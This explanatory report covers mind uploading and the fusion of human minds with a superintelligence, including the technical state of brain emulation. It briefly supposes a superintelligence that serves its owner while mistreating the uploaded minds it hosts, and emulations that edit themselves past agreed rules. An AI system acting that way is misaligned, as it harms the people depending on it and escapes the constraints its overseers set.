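# Posthumans: fusing human minds with a digital brain inside a superintelligence

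## What is a posthuman inside a superintelligence?

Futurists use "posthuman" to mean a being descended from humans whose capacities exceed ours so far that it no longer clearly counts as human. A person with a redesigned genome and a lifespan of a thousand years would qualify. Another kind of posthuman would have no body. A computer within a machine far more intelligent than any human would run a detailed model of a particular person's brain, and the model and the machine would exchange signals or even share memory. If the model really were that person, the person would survive without their original body.

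No machine is far more intelligent than humans in every domain, and no laboratory has modelled a human brain closely enough to reproduce anyone's thoughts. The idea of combining the two still has prominent admirers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked for years about a "merge" between people and AI. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that in the extreme version "we get our brains uploaded into the cloud". Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, firmly opposes the idea. According to the same article, Altman has also suggested that the merge might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. Because "merge" can mean anything from chatting with an AI to giving up one's body, the subject needs more precise terms.

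### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a system whose intellect far exceeds that of humans in virtually every domain, including strategic planning and working out what other people are thinking. It need not be a computer; the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that selective breeding could in principle produce a biological one. However, the proposals for digital posthumans all assume an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

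An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, describes alignment work as an attempt to align an AI's values or goals with ours. Whether the match is with its makers or with humanity matters a good deal to anyone who plans to live inside a superintelligence, because it could serve its owner faithfully and still treat its residents badly.

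A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from a living brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, and electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease already send signals into the nervous system. A transhuman is a person who has technological enhancements, such as a brain implant, but is still partly biological and may later become posthuman.

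A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and thought. An upload is an emulation that engineers make from a specific person and intend as the continuation of that person's life. *Theological and Ethical Aspects of Mind Transfer in Transhumanism* (Osiński, 2021) summarises the method enthusiasts usually have in mind, which is to map every neural connection in the brain exactly and then copy the connections into a simulation. The map of a brain's neurons and their connections is called its connectome. Whether a connectome alone would be enough is a separate question. The term "upload" refers to what the engineers intend, whether or not the emulation does continue the person's life.

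### The other meaning of "posthuman"

The term "posthuman" is also used in critical theory, where it has little to do with uploading. Posthumanism in that field is mostly a critique of humanism. Writers such as the philosopher Rosi Braidotti object to the idea that a human being is a self-contained rational subject who stands above animals, machines and the rest of nature. In their view, people can already be posthuman without any new technology, because that idea never described them accurately.

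Transhumanism is a programme for changing people. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes it as mainly an American secular scientific project, whose proponents expect a technologically enhanced, computational form of the species to follow the present one. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes transhumanists as placing apes, humans and posthumans on a single scale, as the same thing at different stages of development. The chapter also argues that transhumanism and posthumanism are harder to separate than people assume, because both start from the idea that particular technologies put the meaning of "human" in question. Antihumanism, by contrast, grew out of a dispute within philosophy about the importance of the thinking subject, which did not involve technology.

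From here on, this report uses "posthuman" in the transhumanist sense, which does not necessarily involve computers. TechCentral notes that some transhumanists advocate uploading the mind and settling the cosmos, while others think people should remain organic and improve their biology.

### Four ways to join a person to a machine

Proposals for uniting a person with a machine differ most in what would happen to the body, who would control the equipment, and whether the person could back out afterwards. In this report, a hosted mind is an upload that runs on a superintelligence's hardware but keeps its own memory and makes its own decisions. A linked mind is a hosted mind that also exchanges signals directly with the superintelligence and can be disconnected intact. A fused mind is an upload that shares memory and processing with the superintelligence, so that neither can be removed intact.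 A biological person with an implant is a useful comparison for all three.

| Arrangement | What is left of the body | Who owns the hardware | Can the person leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological person with an implant | All of it, plus a device | The person carries the device; a company may control its software and any remote computers | Usually, by switching the device off or having it out, unless the brain has come to depend on it |
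| Hosted mind | Nothing biological; perhaps a simulated or robotic body | Whoever owns the superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself | Only by moving to another computer, if one exists and the host permits the transfer |
| Linked mind | As for a hosted mind | As for a hosted mind | It can leave the link intact; leaving the host is as hard as for a hosted mind |
| Fused mind | As for a hosted mind | As for a hosted mind, and the owner's reach extends to the person's own memories | Not intact |

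Enthusiasts tend to skip the ownership column. Torres asks who will own the computers on which digital minds exist, a question with no good analogue in ordinary life. Unlike a tenant who falls out with a landlord, a hosted mind cannot just walk out, because all of its thoughts consist of processing that the machine supplies.

The linked mind looks like the sensible compromise, and people who favour close contact with AI often ask for something like it. In the online dialogue *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, Helm-Burger and the pseudonymous mishka discuss what mishka calls a reasonable demand, that a person joined to a digital system be able to repeatedly disconnect, take a long break and reconnect. mishka has in mind living people using external, non-surgical interfaces. A living person who disconnects still has her own body, but a linked mind goes back to being a hosted mind on the same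 hardware. mishka also concedes that even with the breaks, nobody can be very sure what sort of hybrid would result.

Ada, a made-up example, is an upload whose mind is fused with a superintelligence. To remember her mother's kitchen, she fetches an image that the superintelligence stores once for her and ten thousand other people with kitchens in their past. The superintelligence also does part of her planning and uses some of what was once her visual cortex for its own work. If an engineer cut every connection between them, Ada's program would be incomplete, lacking the memory of the kitchen and much of her judgement, and the superintelligence would be missing parts too. Whether an upload that communicates with a superintelligence is fused with it depends on where its memories are stored and where its processing happens.

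An implant can also gradually lead to that condition. *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a speculative essay on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines an implant that slowly takes over a person's mind. Surgeons could remove or downgrade it if they noticed early, but removal might no longer be possible once the implant had become the main seat of the person's consciousness. The technologist Trent McConaghy presents a similar transition as appealing. In the podcast episode *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*, he talks about people who, at 94 or so, might switch from their "bio-stack" brain to the "silicon-stack" side that an interface had built up alongside it. Both accounts assume that a mind can move gradually into an implant, which no experiment has shown. If they are right, whether a person can leave depends on how much of their mind has already moved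 into the implant.

### From Bernal to Kurzweil

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people who, late in life, would have their brains moved into small cylinders with mechanical senses and limbs. He supposed that these brains could connect to one another and form a compound mind. New members would replace those who died, but the memories of the dead would already be shared with the rest, so the compound mind would be close to immortal. Bernal kept the living brain tissue, but his book already contains much of the later debate, including the doubt about what exactly survives.

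In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a robot surgeon that works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the mind is in a machine. In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. One way this could happen, he wrote, was that interfaces between humans and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.

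According to Forbes' *The Economic Singularity and the Five As* (2025), the word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which the normal rules stop working, and the computing pioneer John von Neumann first applied it to human affairs in the 1950s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date at 2045 and presented the event as a merger in which humans would become mostly non-biological. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that by then people would be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold", and that it is very hard to imagine what this will be like. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. He expects the first step to be a link between the brain's outer layers and computers in the cloud, with the body still in place.

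The philosopher David Pearce called scenarios of this kind "fusion" to distinguish them from futures in which machines replace humans and from futures in which humans stay biological and rewrite their own genes. The category is broad enough to include both Kurzweil's cloud-connected brain, which a person might still be able to unplug from, and the fused mind described in the table, where unplugging is impossible.

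### Czarnecki's Posthumans

Most of these authors expect technology to bring about the merger at its own pace, but the London futurist Tony Czarnecki treats it as a political project. He is the managing partner of Sustensis, a think tank that describes itself on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. Sustensis places itself loosely within transhumanism and says that it takes up only some of the movement's concerns. It says humanity must begin with an urgent reform of democracy and a more planetary outlook, and develop a mature organisation such as the European Union into a "Human Federation". People would then coexist with superintelligence until humanity evolves into a new species, which Sustensis calls Posthumans.

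Czarnecki has argued for the programme in print and in person. In December 2019 he presented a forthcoming book, *Democracy for Human Federation*, at an event with David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, as respondent. The event notice, Federal Trust's *Preparing Humanity for coexistence with Superintelligence* (2019), ranks AI among the biggest risks of the following two decades. He also writes a book series called *Posthumans*, and the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* interviewed him about one of its books, *Becoming a Butterfly*. The podcast later covered his paper "How Might Transhumans Control Superintelligence?", whose title reflects his most distinctive claim, that enhanced humans could steer AI. *Artificial Intelligence and You*'s episode 134 (2023) reports that he expects a "tipping point" in 2030.

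The Sustensis sequence is much more specific about its beginning than its end. It names an institution that could grow into the federation, but gives only a name for the new species. The self-description leaves unclear whether a Posthuman would have a body or run on hardware that someone else owned, and whether a person could decline to become one. It would fit either a fused mind or a biological transhuman with an excellent implant.

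### "Digital posthumans"

Torres describes posthumans more exactly, in order to attack the idea. In the *Nation*, Torres argues that uploaded minds would have no physical body, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits at will. The boundaries between individuals would weaken until everyone merged into one hive mind. The result would differ so much from a biological human that it would count as a new species, the "digital posthumans".

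The label is useful, but the description combines traits that need not occur together. An upload could be bodiless and ageless and still keep its memories to itself, as a hosted mind does by definition. Digital minds would not necessarily share everything just because they could, though Torres may still be right that pressures would lead them to do so.

Torres's use of "posthuman" also shifts a little. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that most believers in a posthuman future want posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings. They hope for an aligned ASI because it would let them merge with machines and upload their minds. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) calls ASI itself a form of digital posthumanity. But a machine designed from scratch descends from humans only in the sense that people made it. The first sense is the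 one that matters for questions about survival and identity, because those posthumans have a human past.

### Digital humans and merging

Even for that being, it makes a large difference whether engineers leave the brain's workings alone after copying them. In a dialogue with Nathan Helm-Burger, mishka asks whether digital humans and humans who merge with AI are really different. Helm-Burger, who studied neuroscience and now worries mainly about AI catastrophe, answers that they are, because of the constraint of leaving the copied brain's workings alone.

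He defines a digital human as an emulation of a human brain that can act and change only according to highly accurate rules that researchers would derive from detailed observation of real neurons. No outside program may monitor or adjust its simulated cells, and it may grow new neurons only in the ways and to the extent that a normal biological brain can. It need not be a copy of a particular person, but if it is, he calls it an upload. Even with these limits, a digital human would not age, and it could travel at the speed of a data connection, copy itself, keep backups, and run much faster than a living brain.

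Merging with AI has no such rules. Helm-Burger's examples include an implant through which an AI reads from or writes to a brain, an AI that controls most of what a group of people see and hear while taking instructions from them, and a digital human with a high-bandwidth connection to an AI. In each case, the easiest way to make the partnership more powerful is to enlarge the AI's part, and a digital human under biological rules has no equivalent part.

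The two categories overlap. Helm-Burger counts a digital human who communicates with an AI only through emulated senses as merging, although this need not break the neuron rules. The rules concern how a mind runs, while merging concerns what it is connected to. So a hosted mind may or may not be a digital human in his sense, and a linked mind has merged with an AI but might still follow the rules if it used only its emulated eyes and ears. A fused mind cannot follow them, because sharing memory and processing with a superintelligence means that outside processes act directly on the simulated brain.

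Helm-Burger fears that if an emulation dropped the rules and edited itself freely, it might turn up its own pleasure, fail to see how hard that state would be to escape, and stop dealing with the world. Or, in a competitive economy, it might make itself a little keener on work. Each such edit would make it care a little less about everything else, and so make the next edit easier to accept.

mishka agrees about the dangers and doubts the fence. A digital human would know that direct changes to its own architecture might bring many orders of magnitude more ability than anything the rules permit. Keeping to them would depend on promises, honourably kept against huge temptation, and on technical barriers that make the rules hard to break. Helm-Burger admits he is not sure this would succeed, though he thinks it worth trying. That is a significant concession. A living brain is protected from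 casual redesign by the sheer difficulty of redesigning it, and an emulation would give up most of that protection on the day someone switched it on.

They also expect the two routes to become available at different times. mishka thinks that non-surgical interfaces between people and AI could improve rapidly, while whole-brain emulation may be too far off to matter soon, unless someone finds a way to speed it up beyond our ability to map the brain. Helm-Burger accepts this forecast but sees the delay as an advantage of emulation, because it leaves time to work out the regulations.

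## How could a human mind become a digital one?

There are three main proposals for moving a mind from a brain to a computer. In the scan-and-copy route, technicians preserve a dead brain, image it in minute detail and run a model built from the images. In gradual replacement, surgeons swap a living brain's parts for artificial equivalents while the person stays awake. The cheapest proposal leaves the brain alone and trains a language model on what the person wrote and said. (Stranger ideas exist. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) opens with head transplants, which at least keep the original brain in use.)

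Scan-and-copy has the most research behind it, but the field is tiny. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. In the report's terms, a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, by any means that works, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. An upload would have to be an emulation. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates the difference by comparing a weather forecast, which goes wrong if you push it far enough ahead, with a laptop program that copies the logic of a Nintendo 64 console so faithfully that the old games still run properly.

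To make a digital version of a human mind, engineers would have to preserve the brain, image it, trace its neurons, work out how each connection behaves, run the model, give it a body or some substitute, and test it against the original. Nobody has yet done all of this convincingly for any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons.

### Preserving the brain

No scanner can pick out every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, in a living human brain. The methods that can show synapses need dead tissue, usually cut into very thin slices. So the person has to die first, and someone has to preserve the brain before it decays.

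The leading method for preserving a brain is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians flush out the blood and pump in a fixative related to formaldehyde, which locks proteins in place. They then add antifreeze and cool the brain for storage. The aim is to keep the brain as a record that others could read, and nobody expects the tissue to live again.

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation works well on animals in laboratories. The company 21st Century Medicine entered a pig brain for a prize that requires preserving a large mammal's whole connectome in a form that can be stored for 100 years. Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows the electron microscope images from the evaluation. In 2026, a team associated with the company Nectome described a modified version of the method, also in pigs. Future Timeline (2026) reports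 that it kept neurons, synapses and membranes in very good condition, though the work is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

The difficulty is starting soon enough after death. According to *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), a blog post that relays a press report, the Nectome team found that washout and fixation must start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clotting keeps the fluid from reaching parts of the brain. Few deaths allow for this, because a trained team would need to be at the bedside and know the hour of death in advance.

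Human brains are also large, which slows the spread of antifreeze. In *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues estimate that it takes about 10 months to spread through a whole human brain, and they still found signs of ice. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reviews a 2026 paper in which cooling brains to a glassy state without fixative also damaged the tissue. Plain slow freezing is worse, and the paper's pictures of rabbit brains show large cavities where ice had formed.

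### Would the memories still be there?

Good preservation helps only if memories are stored in the structures that survive it. Fixation stops all brain activity and lets the brain's electrical and chemical gradients dissipate.

There is good evidence that long-term memory can survive a halt in the brain's electrical activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until this activity stops, and the patients keep their memories. Whatever holds those memories must therefore be fairly stable, but the exact structure is harder to identify. When researchers chilled mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the tiny spines that carry many of the neurons' synapses disappeared. The spines came back in the same places on rewarming, which suggests that something else in the tissue had stored their positions.

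For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists: 33 specialists in the physical traces of memory and 279 researchers with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than in finer molecular details. Yet only 45.6% agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included every biomolecule, and 32.1% disagreed. Many respondents thought a reader would also need recordings of changing brain activity.

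The median respondent to the survey gave a 41% chance that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 75% and 10%. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could yield a working emulation with the original's memories was 40%. It rose to 62% if scientists had recorded the activity of that brain's cells before death.

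These numbers are the opinions of the small share of researchers who replied, 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group. One of the survey's authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation. More importantly, the questions assumed perfect preservation, which a hospital could not count on. Still, the jump from 40% to 62% suggests that anyone who plans to be an upload has reason to get their neurons recorded while alive, though this is currently possible only in very small regions during medical treatment.

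### Imaging it

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) Staining a whole brain evenly is hard. *A Scalable Staining Strategy for Whole-Brain Connectomics* presents a 12-step protocol that gets osmium all the way through a mouse brain without cracking it, but a human brain has more than two thousand times the volume.

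An alternative, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells and pulls everything apart evenly until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It also keeps labels attached to particular proteins, which electron microscopes reveal very little about.

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro ¿La copia serías tú?* gives its contents as roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the size of the data as 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, which is 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the same resolution, the raw images would come to

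1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes.

Storing 1.7 zettabytes would take about 85 million hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a similar 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming the microscope divides the tissue into cubes 10 nanometres across. They also report methods that compress such data by a factor of up to 128, which could reduce the 1.7 zettabytes to about 13,000 petabytes.

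Engineers could also delete the images once they had extracted the wiring. But imaging usually destroys the tissue, so if an overlooked feature of the synapses later turned out to matter, the deleted images would have been the only record of it.

### Tracing the neurons

Software turns a stack of images into a connectome by following each neuron's branches from one section to the next. People then check the result, because one wrong join can attach half of one cell to half of another.

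The best finished example is the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an entire adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Mapping this brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took six years and involved hundreds of scientists, a worldwide community of proofreaders and various AI tools, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. People had fully checked only 104 of the about 16,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of human cortex when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it.

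Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion or so neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

Estimates differ on how much further the price will fall. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. The essay now puts the job at about five years and $100 million. It credits expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre, which contains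 a billion cubic microns, would take nearly 15,000 hours, so the plan relies on doing a great deal of work in parallel. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years.

If the cheaper estimate is right and also holds for human brains, mapping a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. That is a lot to spend on one person, though a government could afford it.

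### Working out what each synapse does

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how the connection changes with use. Sometimes it doesn't show whether the effect is to excite or to inhibit. For the fly, researchers used software to guess each neuron's chemical messenger from the neuron's appearance, then used that guess to decide whether to count its signals as positive or negative.

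The small worm *C. elegans* is the standard cautionary example. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring diagram in 1986. About ten complete connectomes of individual worms now exist. On the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the report's lead author quotes the usual complaint, "Still no convincing digital worm." That is a little harsh, since current models do link a worm's neurons to a simulated body and reproduce some basic behaviours. But four decades after the diagram was published, nobody has built a faithful digital worm. Part of the reason is that neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Nobody has recorded all the worm's neurons at once, either, and the best recordings capture about half.

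The obvious remedy is to record a brain's activity before slicing it. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, did this for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. Its scientists recorded tens of thousands of neurons while the mouse viewed images, then reconstructed the same tissue. They found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, most of which only software has checked. The dataset is one of very few that match neurons' structure with their activity.

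Zanichelli and colleagues hope that such data will reveal a general rule for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers could learn the rule in small animals, which they can record thoroughly, and then apply it to a dead human brain. Everything else depends on this step, and nobody knows whether the rule exists in a usable form.

Some people think the worm is misleading. Under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one commenter argues that each cell in a network of a hundred neurons has its own job, so every cell has to be right. In a large brain, the cells are more interchangeable and the overall pattern of connections matters most, so small random errors would cancel out. Another commenter replies that the errors might not be random. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes one kind of signalling all over the brain, and with it the person's whole state of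 mind. The first commenter answers that LSD's effects already show up in small groups of neurons in a dish, so simple tests would catch that kind of mistake. However, such tests would only catch mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

### Running the model

Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail, and people still quote its figures. The workshop's participants favoured three of these levels. The simplest tracks which neurons fire and when, the next adds the electrical behaviour of each cell's membrane and branches, and the most detailed adds concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the corresponding estimates as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. Other authors' figures for the brain range from 10^12 to 10^28, which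 shows how little anyone knows about which details matter.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to reach the simplest level by about 2019 if the industry's rate of progress held, and the electrical level by about 2033. The first forecast was nearly right, as supercomputers passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022. No human emulation followed, because researchers lack the necessary data about brains. Teams have since simulated close to a human brain's number of neurons, but the neurons were highly simplified and the wiring was not copied from any person's brain, since no human connectome exists.

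Memory is now a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes for a whole mouse brain. One top-end chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but it holds only 288 gigabytes. If human neurons need the same amount, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Raw images of one or two cubic millimetres of brain take up about as much space, so the model would be roughly a million times smaller than the whole-brain scan it came from.

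We can estimate the power needed for the simplest level, 10^18 operations per second, from the performance of current AI chips. At full load, one chip draws about 1,000 watts and performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for speed | 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^15) | 500 |
| Power for those chips | 500 × 1,000 watts | 500 kilowatts |
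| Compared with a 20-watt brain | 500,000 ÷ 20 | 25,000 times as much |
| Chips needed for memory | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes ÷ 288 gigabytes | about 4,500 to 9,000 |
| Power for those chips | 4,500 to 9,000 × 1,000 watts | 4.5 to 9 megawatts |
| Compared with a 20-watt brain | 4.5 to 9 million ÷ 20 | 225,000 to 450,000 times as much |

The larger figures are probably more realistic, because the model has to fit in memory before it can run. Cheaper memory or chips designed for the purpose could lower them. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one person would cost about $1,200 a day in the best case and more than $10,000 a day if the number of chips is set by how much memory the model needs.

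If the simplest level is not enough, the model would need far more power. On the same chips, 10^22 operations per second would take 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, and 10^25 would take more electricity than the whole world generates.

### Giving it a body

Engineers have to connect the model's sensory neurons to substitutes for eyes and skin, and its outgoing signals to something that moves. Without these connections, the digital mind would have a poor existence, and nobody could tell whether the model worked.

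In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team had joined several existing models together.

The brain was an earlier model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to the FlyWire connectome. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks a little charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physical model with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a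 handful of neurons that carry commands down from the brain in a real fly, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves, which changes what it senses.

Much of the fly's skill was already built into its body, where separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, handled the leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, do that work, and Eon did not model them. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Andregg's explanation that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script would have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

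Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the result and quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who suspects that any random network attached to Eon's body model might have walked as well. Eon says it chose its links between brain and body by hand, so the two set-ups differ. But the worm experiment shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic fly brain.

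Eon itself admits most of this. It describes the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative", lists hunger, learning and hormones among the missing features, and warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The engineering was useful, but "upload" was the wrong word for the result. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had advised Eon privately, says he had told the company not to use the word without very good evidence.

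In a human upload, the equivalent of those trained leg controllers would be a language model. If engineers built a poor emulation of someone's brain, the language model could turn any vague signal of hunger into a fluent, affectionate request for soup. The family might be delighted, even though they would mostly be talking to the language model.

### Testing it against the original

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that testers should therefore look inside a digital fly and check whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, for example, and a faithful copy should show the same activity there. The copy should also switch between internal states as the animal does, such as when it gets hungry. Finally, it should have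 the memories of the particular fly whose brain was imaged, because a model that passes every other test without them is only a good model of a generic fly.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a set of tests for comparing a copied brain with the original, even for insects. Testing a human upload would be harder because scanning destroys the original, so testers could compare the copy only with recordings from before death and with other people's memories. They might ask it about an event that the person never wrote down but a sister can confirm. This would catch a crude fake, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether the upload would make the same decisions as the original ten years later. Even a perfect score would not show whether the upload was conscious or whether it was the same person.

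The first real evidence may come from memory. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), five experts discuss the prospects of reading a "nontrivial" memory from an animal's connectome. If someone managed it, say by recovering a learned maze route from a dead mouse's wiring, the group of sceptics in the neuroscientists' survey would have to shrink.

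People who work on emulation expect results sooner than neuroscientists in general. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons might arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which publicises the same report, says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Respondents to the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave median dates of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. Some of the gap may exist because people choose to work on what they think is possible. The survey also dates from 2024, before some of the recent fall in costs. Neither group has much of a track record in predicting progress on emulation.

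### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

Gradual replacement is the robot surgeon's method from Moravec's *Mind Children*, and the philosopher David Chalmers has recommended it for reasons of survival and identity. Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) quotes him telling a conference, "Gradual uploading is the way to go, neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout." The method's one real engineering advantage over scan-and-copy is that the brain is still alive. A device could record how a neuron responded for weeks before taking over its job. If the new part worked badly, the patient could say so and the surgeon could switch it off, provided the old cell was still there.

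Replacing a brain's neurons with artificial ones would be difficult. Each artificial neuron would have to exchange electrical and chemical signals with thousands of neighbours and keep adjusting its connections as the person learned. At one per second, replacing all 86 billion neurons would take about 2,700 years. To finish in ten years, surgeons would have to replace about 270 every second without stopping, and without damaging the remaining neurons.

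Heat would also be a problem. On the best-case estimate, current chips would use 25,000 times as much power as the brain, or 500 kilowatts, which is more heat than the skull could shed. The replacement parts would need to be about as efficient as living cells, or most of the computation would have to happen outside the head, connected by a fast wireless link. Playboy describes the second arrangement, in which cameras replace the eyes, a network of microprocessors stores memories, and the old brain is discarded as medical waste once its last faculty has moved.

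Errors might also be harder to notice if the change is slow. If every thousandth replacement made someone a little less curious, the person and the doctors might not notice from one week to the next. The patient's reports would come from the altered brain, and no intact original would be left for comparison. Doctors would still need the same tests of internal activity that the Carboncopies Foundation wants for flies.

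### Rebuilding a person from their words

Engineers can already train a language model on someone's letters, messages and recordings, without surgery, and the result may sound very like the person. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast a true emulation with a hypothetical model trained on somebody's diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions. If you ask the model about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

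A person's words don't contain enough information to reconstruct their brain. Recording everything someone said over 80 years, at 15,000 words a day, would produce about 440 million words, or 2.6 gigabytes of plain text. The rough estimate for a running brain model was 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, at least half a million times more. The comparison is crude, because much of the brain's detail may have nothing to do with who someone is. Even so, a great many different brains could have produced the same 440 million words, and the words alone aren't enough to identify which one did. The language model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing. Its guesses will often be right, because people are alike in many ways, but correctly guessing what someone would have said doesn't recover their memory of why they would have said it.

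More data would narrow the range. Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* describes a 2026 review of "digital twins" of the brain, which are models of a particular person's brain kept up to date with continuous measurements. In principle, such a twin could capture some of the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. According to the review, nobody can scan a living brain finely enough, process that much data about one person, or keep the model up to date as the brain constantly changes.

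One commenter on the fly essay predicts that the first human "uploads" will be made from text and behaviour because scanning is so difficult. That seems likely, since a company would need only an archive and a language model. Its customers would have trouble telling what they had bought, because they could check the model's answers against their own memories but couldn't check its answers about things the dead person had never told anyone.

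## What would it take to join that mind to a superintelligence?

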